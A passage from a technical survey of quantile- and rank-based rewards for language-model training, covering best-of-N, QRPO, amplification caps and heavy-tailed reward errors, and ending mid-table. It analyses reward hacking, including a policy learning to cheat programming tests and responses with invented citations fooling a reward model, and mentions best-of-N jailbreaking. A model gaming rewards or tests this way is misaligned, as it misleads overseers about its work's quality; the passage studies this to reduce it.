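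The logarithm also works when N is not a whole number. A beta of 0.3 corresponds to N = 4.33, and although nobody can draw 4.33 samples, the formula for the distribution is still defined. Beirami and colleagues note that distillation methods use this extension.

### Models that will be sampled several times

Many developers will go on sampling a model several times after training it. If a user will see the best of N responses from the trained model, the relevant question is how often that response beats the best of N from the reference policy. Let $F(u)$ be the share of the trained policy's responses at or below quantile $u$. The best of N such responses lies at or below $u$ with probability $F(u)^N$, and the best of N reference responses has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the trained policy wins with probability

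$$1-N\int_0^1 F(u)^N\,u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The opposite case matters for safety. An attacker can send the same harmful request many times and keep the worst response, a tactic called best-of-N jailbreaking. If we compare the worst of N responses from each policy, the trained policy wins with probability

$$N\int_0^1\big(1-F(u)\big)^N(1-u)^{N-1}\,du.$$

For best-of-N, Balashankar and colleagues propose the exponential transform $e^{tu}$ with a positive $t$, which is steepest at the top. For worst-of-N, they use $-e^{tu}$ with a negative $t$, which is steepest at the bottom. The minus sign keeps the function increasing.

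Another candidate is the inverse normal function, $\Phi^{-1}(u)$, which gives the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal variable has quantile $u$. The median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. This turns ranks back into unbounded scores with a bell-shaped distribution. The optimal policy's rewards are then normal with mean $1/\beta$, and the KL divergence is $1/(2\beta^2)$.

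The table gives the win rates of five transforms from the formulas above, with beta set so that every policy is 1.20 nats from the reference policy.

| Transform | Beta | One response each | Best of four each | Worst of four each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.110 | 89.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| $\log u$ | 0.143 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 99.3% |
| $e^{10u}$ | 4,900 | 83.0% | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| $-e^{-10u}$ | 0.00046 | 87.9% | 84.8% | 99.7% |
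| $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ | 0.644 | 86.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

With the logarithm, taking the best of four responses from each policy does not change the win rate. The best of four responses from a best-of-8 policy is the best of 32 reference draws, which beats the best of four other reference draws with probability 32/36, still 8/9.

The function $e^{10u}$ gains 5 points over the plain quantile on best-of-four because it makes excellent responses more likely, and the selection step discards the poor responses it allows. Those poor responses make it the worst choice under attack. About 14% of the trained model's responses come from the bottom half of the reference distribution, so an attacker with four attempts has a 45% chance of getting at least one of them. A developer would want to be fairly sure how people will use the model before choosing this transform.

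On these figures the inverse normal function looks underrated. It comes within a point of $e^{10u}$ on best-of-four and keeps a 94% win rate under attack. But it is infinite at 0 and 1, so a response that beats all k reference samples would get an infinite reward. The add-one count doesn't fix this, because it also gives such a response a quantile of 1. Adding a half to the count and dividing by k + 1 keeps the estimate strictly between 0 and 1, but it also caps the reward (at 1.89 when k = 16), even though the function itself is unbounded.

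Balashankar and colleagues also derive the best transform for each procedure. For best-of-N its slope is

$$N^2F(u)^{N-1}u^{N-1}.$$

With N = 4 and before training changes the policy, $F(u)=u$, so the slope is 0.25 at the median and 16 at the top. The slope depends on $F$, which depends on the transform, so they compute the two in turn until neither changes. In the resulting curves, $e^{5u}$ is almost as good as the optimum for best-of-2, as are $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4, $e^{-5u}$ for worst-of-2 and $e^{-10u}$ for worst-of-4.

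In all these comparisons, the KL penalty applies to the trained policy itself, not to the best or worst of its N responses. Balashankar and colleagues justify this by arguing that the same model will have other uses, so its ordinary responses should stay close to the reference policy.

### Policy gradients and the PaLM 2 experiments

The transformed quantile enters ordinary reinforcement learning in place of the score. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response $y$ from the current policy and changes the model's parameters in the direction

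$$\left(f(\hat u(y))-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-b\right)\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

The update makes the response more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. The baseline $b$ reduces noise without changing the average update. PPO works in much the same way, but it learns a baseline for each prompt and limits the size of each update. To change the transform, a developer has to edit one line of the reward code and retune beta.

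The retuning can be drastic, as the beta column of the table shows. As a rule of thumb, Matrenok and colleagues suggest scaling beta by the ratio of the slopes at $u=1$ when switching between two bounded transforms. This works tolerably for the logarithm, which has the same slope at 1 as the plain quantile. The rule therefore leaves beta at 0.110, while the value needed is 0.143. For $e^{10u}$ the rule gives about 24,000, five times too much, because the slope of that function changes quickly near $u=1$. Solving the KL formula numerically is safer and takes no longer.

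Balashankar and colleagues tested their transforms with PPO on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model were small versions of Google's PaLM 2, and each prompt had 100 reference samples. They trained with a range of betas and plotted win rate against KL divergence for each method. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 model that agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of held-out pairs. They compare this with reported agreement between human raters, which is often below 77%.

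| Task | Procedure | Transform | Largest gain over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | best-of-4 | $e^{10u}$ | 3% |
| Summaries | best-of-4 | $e^{10u}$ | 8% |
| Harmlessness | worst-of-4 | $-e^{-10u}$ | 5% |

The baselines were PPO on raw scores, BOND, BoNBoN and IPO, none of which accounts for later sampling. These gains are the largest reported, so the typical gain is smaller. They are still about the size the theory predicts, since $e^{10u}$ should beat the logarithm by 6 points on best-of-4 at 1.20 nats.

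On helpfulness, $e^{5u}$ did better for best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4, as their calculations had predicted. Both beat the rival methods at N = 2, 4 and 32, so an exponent chosen for a different N still helped. The exponentials also beat those methods when the model drew up to 32 responses, stopping once one passed the 85th percentile of the reference scores.

The plain quantile was the best choice when each policy gave a single response. It had a better trade-off than the alternatives on both dialogue tasks and matched them on summaries. The comparison with raw-score PPO is the cleanest evidence for quantiles in these experiments, because only the reward differs. However, the judge was trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model, so the two may make the same mistakes.

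### Fitting the target by regression

QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, takes a more direct route. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives, for every response,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=f(u(y))-\beta\log Z.$$

If the right-hand side is known, training becomes a regression. QRPO minimises the average squared difference between the two sides, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$:

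$$\left(f(\hat u(y))-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2.$$

The responses can come from anywhere, including an old dataset or another model. $Z$ is usually unknown, so other methods of this kind need pairs of responses to the same prompt and subtract one response's equation from the other's to remove it. With quantiles, $Z$ is a one-dimensional integral. It equals $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for the plain quantile, $\beta/(\beta+1)$ for the logarithm and $e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$ for the inverse normal function. For other transforms, one can evaluate the integral numerically, once for each $\beta$.

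With raw scores, one would have to estimate $Z$ by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over reference responses. If the scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, an average over $n$ responses has a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the root contains $e^{100}$, hence Matrenok and colleagues' figure of about $10^{40}$ responses per prompt.

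That comparison overstates the advantage of quantiles. On those raw scores, a beta of 0.1 gives a target policy 50 nats from the reference, whereas with the plain quantile the target is only 1.3 nats away. If beta on the raw scores is large enough that the target is also 1.3 nats away, about 1,250 responses per prompt give $Z$ to within 10%. This is still far more than the 1 to 20 reference samples that QRPO uses, and the number needed grows quickly with distance. It exceeds 13 million at 5.9 nats, the distance of the plain quantile's target for a beta of 0.001. So the exact constant helps modestly when optimisation is weak and much more when it is strong.

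When QRPO trains on the policy's own responses, its gradient has the same form as the REINFORCE update, with $\beta\log Z$ as the baseline. Matrenok and colleagues show that this constant is the optimal policy's average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. In this setting, the two methods make the same average update up to a constant factor, and the practical difference is that QRPO can also use other data.

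### Which responses become more likely

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the log-ratio in the loss is zero. At this point, QRPO raises the probability of a response only if its quantile exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which for the plain quantile is close to $1+\beta\log\beta$. The last two columns of the table show how far the optimal policy moves the log-probability of the best response and of a median one.

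| Beta | Threshold | Reference responses above it | Best response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23% | +2.3 nats | −2.7 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 5% | +4.6 nats | −45 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.7% | +6.9 nats | −493 nats |

With a small beta, nearly all the training makes responses less likely, and the loss doesn't control which other responses gain the probability these lose. Matrenok and colleagues observed this with the preference dataset whose better and worse responses had average quantiles of 0.91 and 0.45. With a beta of 0.1, the better responses became more likely and the worse ones less likely, but with betas of 0.01 and below, both became less likely.

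Even so, their best chat model came from a beta of 0.0003. They attribute this to generalisation, arguing that when a model learns to avoid bad responses more than mediocre ones, good responses it has never seen can become more likely. With one reference sample per prompt, the target was a rise of 8 nats for a response that beat the sample and a fall of 3,325 nats for one that lost, so losing responses dominated the early updates.

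In runs with small betas, the model improved quickly at first and later deteriorated sharply. Matrenok and colleagues consider such settings unsuitable for a model with many uses, where damage to other abilities could go unnoticed. This is one reason they prefer several rounds with a larger beta. They show that two rounds at some beta reach the same optimum as one round at half that beta, which is true if the reward stays the same between rounds. If each round instead measures quantiles against the new reference policy, two rounds of the log-quantile with a beta of 1 give best-of-4, but one round with a beta of 1/2 gives only best-of-3.

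### QRPO against methods that learn from pairs

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses. DPO and SimPO learn only from which response is better, but SimPO drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token. REBEL fits the difference between the two responses' raw scores.

They trained 225 models with each method. Of these, 216 were chat models, one for every combination of two starting models (Llama 8B and Mistral 7B), two datasets, six ways of preparing the training responses, and nine pairs of learning rate and beta. They trained the other nine to solve LeetCode programming problems. For each method, they picked the best chat model on one set of prompts and tested it on another set and on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a language model compares each answer with GPT-4's. The table shows AlpacaEval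 win rates after the benchmark's correction for length.

| Starting model and dataset | QRPO | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 44.0% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

QRPO leads clearly with Llama but barely or not at all with Mistral. Without the correction for length, SimPO and DPO both beat it on Mistral with Magpie-Air, 50% to 47%, and DPO beats it on Mistral with UltraFeedback, 39% to 37%. QRPO also never has the highest uncorrected average score from the reward model used in training. SimPO scores higher in both Llama settings and DPO in both Mistral settings, though some margins are tiny. Correcting these scores for length puts QRPO first for Llama but not for Mistral.

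On LeetCode, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. The starting model passed 20.9% on the test problems. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%. On the validation problems, however, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%. Each set had only about 110 problems, so QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO on the test problems may be partly due to how the problems were split. The published error bars don't show whether the lead is reliable, because they come from sampling the same trained model three times and leave out the variation between training runs.

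The comparison with REBEL comes closest to a test of quantiles against raw scores, and QRPO did better on all four AlpacaEval rows and on LeetCode. But REBEL learns from pairs of responses while QRPO learns from single ones, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Training with QRPO's loss and several different transforms, with everything else fixed, would give better evidence about the choice of $f$.

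### Does the choice of transform matter when beta is small?

Matrenok and colleagues prove that, for a small enough beta, bounded transforms lead to nearly the same optimal policy if they increase smoothly and have a finite value and a positive slope at $u=1$. As beta falls, the policy concentrates on the very best responses, where any such transform is approximately linear, and rescaling beta makes the slopes equal. The logarithm meets these conditions near $u=1$, and its unbounded fall near $u=0$ hardly matters because the policy almost never produces responses ranked that low. The inverse normal function has no finite value at $u=1$, so the theorem does not cover it.

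According to the paper, the KL divergence between two such policies shrinks in proportion to beta, with a coefficient that changes sign when the two functions are swapped. That coefficient is wrong, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. The conclusion still holds, because the divergence shrinks with the square of beta. For the plain quantile and its logarithm, the divergence is 0.035 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 0.00026 nats at 0.01.

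Yet in preliminary experiments, reported without figures, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile. The theorem describes the optimum, which no training run gets near when beta is small, but the transform still affects the updates during training. With a beta of 0.001, the first update pushes down a response at the 1st percentile almost five times as hard under the logarithm as under the plain quantile, while the push on a response at the 90th percentile is nearly the same. A larger share of training on the logarithm therefore goes to suppressing responses that the policy would soon stop giving anyway.

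How small beta must be depends on how sharply the function bends near the top. When beta is small and the slopes are equal, the divergence from the plain quantile is about a hundred times as large for $e^{10u}$ as for the logarithm. At 1.20 nats the policies are still very different, which is why the choice of function mattered so much in the best-of-four column.

The number of reference samples also limits the choice of function. With k = 1, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so a transform with finite values at both ends can give only two rewards, $f(0)$ and $f(1)$. A response with true quantile $p$ then has an average reward of $f(0)+p\,(f(1)-f(0))$, which is linear in $p$ for any such transform. QRPO's chat runs on Magpie-Air used one reference sample, so another bounded transform would have had the same effect as a different beta. A function such as $e^{10u}$, which depends on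 distinguishing the 95th percentile from the 99th, needs closer to the 100 samples that Balashankar and colleagues drew.

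## Why bounded ranks limit extreme scores but not wrong rankings

A reward model measures quality imperfectly, and a policy trained on its scores may learn to exploit its errors. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is harder to exploit than the raw score, because it depends only on rank and because it penalises bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones. Balashankar and colleagues also expect quantiles to be more robust.

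Whether the conjecture holds depends on the kind of error. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the gold reward is the better measure of quality that it stands in for. A magnitude outlier is a response whose proxy score is far above all others. An ordering error occurs when the proxy ranks a worse response above a better one. A worthless response with an enormous proxy score involves both errors, and converting scores to quantiles removes the enormous size but still leaves the response ranked first.

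### The amplification cap

Best-of-N can return a response only if at least one of the N draws is that response. Each draw produces it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)\le N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

This bound holds with or without ties, and however bad the reward model is. It also holds for any group of responses taken together. If a thousand tricks fool the reward model and together appear in 0.01% of the reference policy's responses, they appear in at most 0.19% of best-of-19 responses.

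The amplification cap is the largest factor by which the optimal policy can raise a response's probability over the reference policy. For a transform $f$ of the quantile, the optimal policy multiplies each probability by $e^{f(u)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant. Since $f$ is increasing, the factor is largest at $u=1$:

$$\text{cap}=\frac{e^{f(1)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

For the log-quantile with $\beta=1/(N-1)$, the numerator is 1 and $Z$ is $1/N$, so the cap is N. For the plain quantile, the constant $Z$ that Matrenok and colleagues derive gives

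$$\text{cap}=\frac{1}{\beta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})},$$

which is very close to $1/\beta$ for any beta in common use. Raw scores have no cap, because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows without limit as the score rises. The inverse normal function of the quantile has none either, because it is infinite at $u=1$.

The inverse normal function is a useful test of the conjecture because it is as invariant to rescaling as the logarithm but has no cap. Invariance alone therefore does not produce a cap. The function's shape also matters, as a comparison at the same KL divergence of 1.20 nats shows.

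| Transform | Beta | Amplification cap |
|---|---|---|
| $-e^{-10u}$ | 0.00046 | 4.9 |
| $\log u$ | 0.143 | 8 |
| $u$ | 0.110 | 9.1 |
| $e^{10u}$ | 4,900 | 25 |
| $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ | 0.644 | none |

Functions that flatten towards the top have lower caps, which supports the second half of the conjecture. But the logarithm's cap is only slightly lower than the plain quantile's, so most of the protection comes from using a bounded function of the rank. No policy with a KL divergence of 1.2 could have a cap below $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, because the KL divergence is an average of log-ratios and an average cannot exceed the largest value.

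A bounded reward is not enough by itself. Suppose every honest attempt at a programming problem fails and scores 0, while a program that cheats the tests scores 1 and has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. With a beta of 0.1, training on this raw reward multiplies the odds of cheating by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy cheats 69% of the time. If the scores were continuous and training used the plain quantile with the same beta, the cap of 10 would hold cheating to 0.1%. Quantiles are spread evenly, so many honest responses would also have high rewards and take up probability that would otherwise go to the cheat.

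With pass/fail scores, the honest responses tie, so the result depends on how the quantile counts ties. If it counts only reference responses strictly below, the cheating program again gets 69%. Counting ties as half lowers this to 1.5%. Counting all responses "at or below" leaves cheating at about its original 0.01%, because honest failures also have a quantile near 1. This last rule protects best against a rare cheat, but it also wouldn't help an equally rare honest solution.

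### A rare exploit

Suppose that reference scores for a prompt follow a standard normal distribution, except that a worthless response with probability 1 in 10,000 scores 8. Training on the raw score multiplies the probability of a response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The average of this factor over the normal scores is $e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$, so the odds of the worthless response under the optimal policy are approximately

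$$0.0001\times\exp\!\left(\frac{8}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

With a beta of 0.5, this is $0.0001\times e^{14}$, or 120 to 1. The policy gives the worthless response 99% of the time.

Without the exploit, training at this beta would move the policy 2 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-19 moves it the same distance and returns the worthless response with probability $1-0.9999^{19}$, or 0.19%. If the worthless response scores 4 instead of 8, its share falls to about 4% under raw-score training but stays at 0.19% under best-of-19.

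The comparison so far is somewhat unfair to raw scores. At a beta of 0.5, the exploit moves the policy 9.1 nats from the reference policy instead of the intended 2. A developer who monitors the KL divergence would notice this and raise beta. The second row of the table shows the result of setting beta so that the policy ends up exactly 2 nats away with the exploit present.

| Training | Exploit scores 4 | Exploit scores 8 | Exploit scores 80 |
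|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, beta of 0.5 | 3.9% | 99% | 100% |
| Raw score, beta reset to give 2 nats | 3.5% | 23% | 28% |
| Inverse normal of the quantile, beta of 0.5 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Best-of-19 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Raising beta helps, but it also weakens training on everything else. When the exploit scores 8, the honest responses average 1.07 after the adjustment, compared with 2 without the exploit. When it scores 80, they average 0.10, because the exploit uses nearly the whole KL budget. Under best-of-19, the honest responses improve almost as much as they would without the exploit.

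The inverse normal row shows what invariance achieves without a cap. Raising the score from 8 to 80 changes nothing, but the exploit's share is still more than 20 times its share under best-of-19. (These figures spread the exploit's probability evenly over the ranks it occupies, since a quantile of exactly 1 would give an infinite reward.)

Ranking protects less as N grows. Best-of-N returns the worthless response 9.5% of the time with N = 1,000 and 63% of the time with N = 10,000. As a rule of thumb, ranking stops helping when N approaches the reciprocal of the exploit's reference probability, because the exploit is then likely to appear among the N draws, and best-of-N selects it whenever it appears.

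### Scores above the reference range

Training can lead a policy to write responses that score higher than almost anything the reference policy writes. These responses all have a quantile of 1, so their log-quantile reward is 0 and raising the score further doesn't increase it. As with saturated estimates, the KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as under the reference policy. If one such response scores 8 and another scores 80, and the reference policy is equally likely to write either, the trained policy will be too.

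With raw scores, the optimal policy can put most of its probability on a response that the reference policy would never write in practice. The earlier 100-token response has a reference probability of about $10^{-30}$. At a beta of 0.5 and with the same normal scores as before, a raw score of 36 gives this response more than half of the optimal policy's probability. Under best-of-19, its probability is at most $19\times10^{-30}$, whatever its score.

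The cap describes the optimal policy, and a real training run can depart from it. When a network learns to write one successful response, it also becomes more likely to write similar ones, and some of those may exploit the reward model. A flat reward doesn't push the policy further in that direction, but only the KL penalty pulls it back. With few reference samples, the reward saturates well within the normal range of scores, so the flat region starts there.

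### Updating the reference policy

If a developer makes the trained policy the new reference and trains again, the cap applies relative to that new reference. Sessa and colleagues show that M rounds of best-of-n amount to best-of-$n^M$ from the original policy, so the cap becomes $n^M$. One round of best-of-2 can at most double a response's probability, while ten rounds can multiply it by up to 1,024. In the example, a worthless response that starts at 0.01% reaches 9.7% after ten rounds and 56% after thirteen.

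Distance from the original policy is a better warning sign than distance from the latest reference, because each round moves the policy only 0.19 nats from that reference, but thirteen rounds move it 8 nats from the original. J-BOND's anchor follows the policy throughout training, so the method has no fixed cap. An optional extra penalty on distance from the anchor slows the growth of the effective N but does not stop it. Protection from over-optimisation therefore depends on when the developer ends the run, and the BOND paper warns that too large an N eventually over-optimises the reward.

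The compounding comes mostly from measuring quantiles against each new reference policy. If quantiles are always measured against the original policy, ten rounds of the log-quantile with a beta of 1 are equivalent to one round with a beta of 0.1. That gives best-of-11, with a cap of 11 instead of 1,024. However, the original policy's samples soon can't be used to distinguish between the trained policy's responses. A developer who wants continued improvement has to stop measuring against the original policy, and so loses the cap of 11.

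### When the top ranks are wrong

A cap of N protects against rare exploits, because N times a tiny probability is still small, but not against common ones. Suppose 5% of reference responses are worthless but contain some feature, such as confident but invented citations, that makes the reward model rank them above everything else. If the reward model ranks the other responses correctly, it orders about 90% of random pairs correctly, yet best-of-19 returns a worthless response with probability $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

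| N | Share of worthless responses | Win rate by proxy reward | Win rate by gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 80% | 66% |
| 10 | 40% | 91% | 56% |
| 19 | 62% | 95% | 37% |

Quality improves at first, because most batches of four contain no worthless response and selection works in those batches. It then declines while the proxy win rate keeps rising. At N = 19, the policy loses to the untrained model more often than it wins. Converting the scores to quantiles cannot prevent this, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and quantiles preserve that incorrect order.

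Subtler errors can have the same effect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses questions with right and wrong answers, and treats best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With N = 2, selection helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With large N, the outcome depends only on the upper tails of the two score distributions. If both distributions are normal, answers from the one with the larger standard deviation eventually fill the top ranks, even if their average score is lower.

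Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The right answer scores higher in 71% of mixed pairs, so the reward model seems useful. An answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time, but one that scores 4 is right only 37% of the time, and one that scores 5 only 12%. Beyond a certain point, a higher score makes an answer less likely to be right, and no increasing function of the score can correct this, because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

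Yano and colleagues estimate where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

$$\log N^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of right and wrong answers and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are their standard deviations. In the example, $N^\star$ is about 7. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would be about 3,000. The formula ignores how common right answers are and gives only a rough scale, but it does show how strongly the safe range of N depends on a small difference in spread.

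The paper also proposes a way to estimate $N^\star$ without knowing which answers are right. The method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean contains the right answers. A developer could try this on stored reference scores before choosing N for distillation. In the earlier example with invented references, however, the method would treat the worthless answers as the right ones, because they form the cluster with the highest scores.

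The same problem appears in robot control, where *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the top-scoring candidate is overestimated more often as N grows. Drawing a candidate at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, helped only modestly.

The logarithm does little to separate good responses from exploits near the top of the ranking. Best-of-19 raises the odds of an exploit at the very top, relative to a good response at the 95th percentile, by a factor of only 2.5. This limits the damage from errors at the top, but it also limits the benefit when the top response really is the best. Errors at the bottom can have a much larger effect, because training can raise a response's probability only by a limited factor but can lower it by any factor. If the reward model wrongly places a good response at the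 10th percentile, perhaps because it is blunt or unusually short, best-of-19 makes it about $5\times10^{16}$ times less likely. The plain quantile at the same KL divergence makes it about 3.5 million times less likely. The trained policy would hardly ever give the response in either case, but the logarithm penalizes it much more heavily during training.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution has a light tail, meaning that very high scores become rare at least as fast as an exponential function decays. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty offers no reliable protection when the tail is heavy.

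Their proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally gives a response with an extreme score. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. This contributes at least $c$ to the average score, and the cost in KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}\right).$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm of 1/P(score > $t$) grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a fixed gain in average score shrinks to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. Suppose scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Raising the share of responses above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% contributes at least 10 points to the average and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, the same 10 points require about 0.0003 nats. The policy can therefore reach any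 average score while staying as close to the reference policy as the developer demands, and its gold reward need not improve at all.

With raw scores, the constant $Z$ in the earlier formulas is infinite at every beta, so there is no optimal policy. With the log-quantile, $Z$ is $1/N$ whatever the shape of the tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure, but that bounding can be a mistake when value really is heavy-tailed. For example, a bounded reward would give a trading system no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

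Ranks prevent the infinite scores, but heavy-tailed errors can still put responses in the wrong order. Another theorem in the paper covers selecting responses whose proxy score, the sum of true quality and an independent error, exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. Selecting responses above a threshold requires only their ranks, so the theorem also applies to rank-based training.

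Suppose a response's total score is the sum of its quality, which is standard normal, and an error that is at least 1 and exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The best 1.1% of responses by total score then have an average quality of 0.77, compared with 2.6 if the ranking were accurate. The best 1 in 7,900 have an average quality of only 0.15, instead of 3.9. A very high total is much more likely to come from a large error than from outstanding quality, so stricter selection mostly finds larger errors.

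*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also finds that best-of-N limits the average proxy score where a KL penalty fails to. If scores exceed $t$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-t^\theta}$, where a $\theta$ below 1 means a heavy tail, the average proxy score under best-of-N grows no faster than $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$, up to a constant.

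Their remedy for training is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen sharply. In its most extreme form, this divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response's probability has risen. Best-of-N automatically keeps this below $\log N$, which restates the amplification cap. The result limits the growth of the proxy reward, but the gold reward may not grow with it, as the theorem about selection by rank shows.

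It is unclear how far these results apply to real reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random token strings, and also tested the larger one on responses from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normal, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have been 13 nats from the chat model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This gain is very small for such a large shift, so heavy tails were not an obvious danger for these two models. However, sampling provides little information about the far tail, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

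Light tails alone don't guarantee safety either. The paper's positive result, that quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens, also requires the errors to be independent of quality. The authors think real reward models break this assumption. The wrong answers with widely spread scores are an example, because the size of the error there depends on whether the answer is right.

### What pairwise accuracy guarantees

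Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure ordering errors directly. Their pairwise error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the proxy and gold rewards disagree about which of two random responses from the reference policy is better. A tie under only one of the rewards counts as half a disagreement. Like the quantile, $\varepsilon$ does not change under rescaling.

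Because of the amplification cap, best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as before. It therefore makes the proxy and gold rewards disagree at most N times as often about whether a response beats a random reference response, so the two win rates differ by at most $N\varepsilon$. In the example with the rare exploit, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0002, so with N = 19 the gap is at most 0.38 percentage points. The actual gap is about 0.18 points.

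The full theorem compares best-of-N with any desired policy, and the shortfall in win rate has two parts. The first is the pairwise error multiplied by N and a logarithmic factor, so it grows with N. The second is a coverage term, which measures how much of the desired policy's probability lies on responses that would need a larger boost than best-of-N can give, and it shrinks as N grows. The best N balances the two, and Sriraman and Block prove that no other method of sampling from the reference policy and scoring the results can guarantee much better.

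For typical reward models, the guarantee is weak. Balashankar and colleagues' judge model disagreed with human preferences on 22% to 24% of pairs. If that were its true pairwise error, $N\varepsilon$ would exceed 1 at N = 5, and the bound would guarantee nothing. People also disagree with each other on many of these pairs, so the true error is probably smaller. But an average over random pairs does not show whether the errors are in the middle of the ranking, where they do little harm, or at the top. A developer choosing N would learn more from checking the reward model on pairs of its highest-ranked responses.

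Because more samples can make best-of-N worse, Sriraman and Block propose a variant whose cap doesn't depend on the number of samples. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the best $1/M$ of them. With many samples, every response in the top $1/M$ becomes M times as likely and all others get zero probability, so the cap stays at M however large N becomes. Extra samples only make the cutoff more precise. No method can have a lower cap at the same KL divergence. At 2 nats, M is 7.4, and the rare exploit's share is 0.07%, compared with 0.19% under best-of-19, while the proxy win rate is 93% instead of 95%.

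A common exploit would still fill much of the top $1/M$. If 5% of responses are worthless but rank highest, a random choice from the top-ranked 1 in 7.4 returns one of them 37% of the time. The guarantees also concern win rates, which count a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one each as a single loss. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not ensure a good average gold reward, because the few pairs that the proxy gets wrong may differ enormously in quality.

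## What experiments show about reward hacking under rank-based rewards

Reward hacking shows up in experiments when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. A decisive test of whether ranks reduce it would train two policies identically, with the same prompts and reward model, except that one is rewarded with raw scores and the other with ranks. It would then compare their gold rewards at equal KL divergence, since otherwise a reward could look safer only because it moved the policy less. The gold reward should come from people or from a judge trained on other data, because a related judge may share the reward model's mistakes. Training must also continue until the gold reward of the policy trained on raw scores falls, because otherwise there is no hacking for ranks to prevent.

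Two runs would show whether quantiles help but not why, because quantiles both ignore the size of scores and stay between 0 and 1. Two more runs would separate these properties, one using a sigmoid of the score, which is bounded but still depends on size, and the other using the inverse normal function of the quantile, which depends only on rank but is unbounded. None of the studies in the table below includes all four runs. Four of the studies come from papers already discussed. The fifth, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tests several ways of reshaping a raw score.

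| Comparison | Only the reward differs? | Equal KL divergence? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
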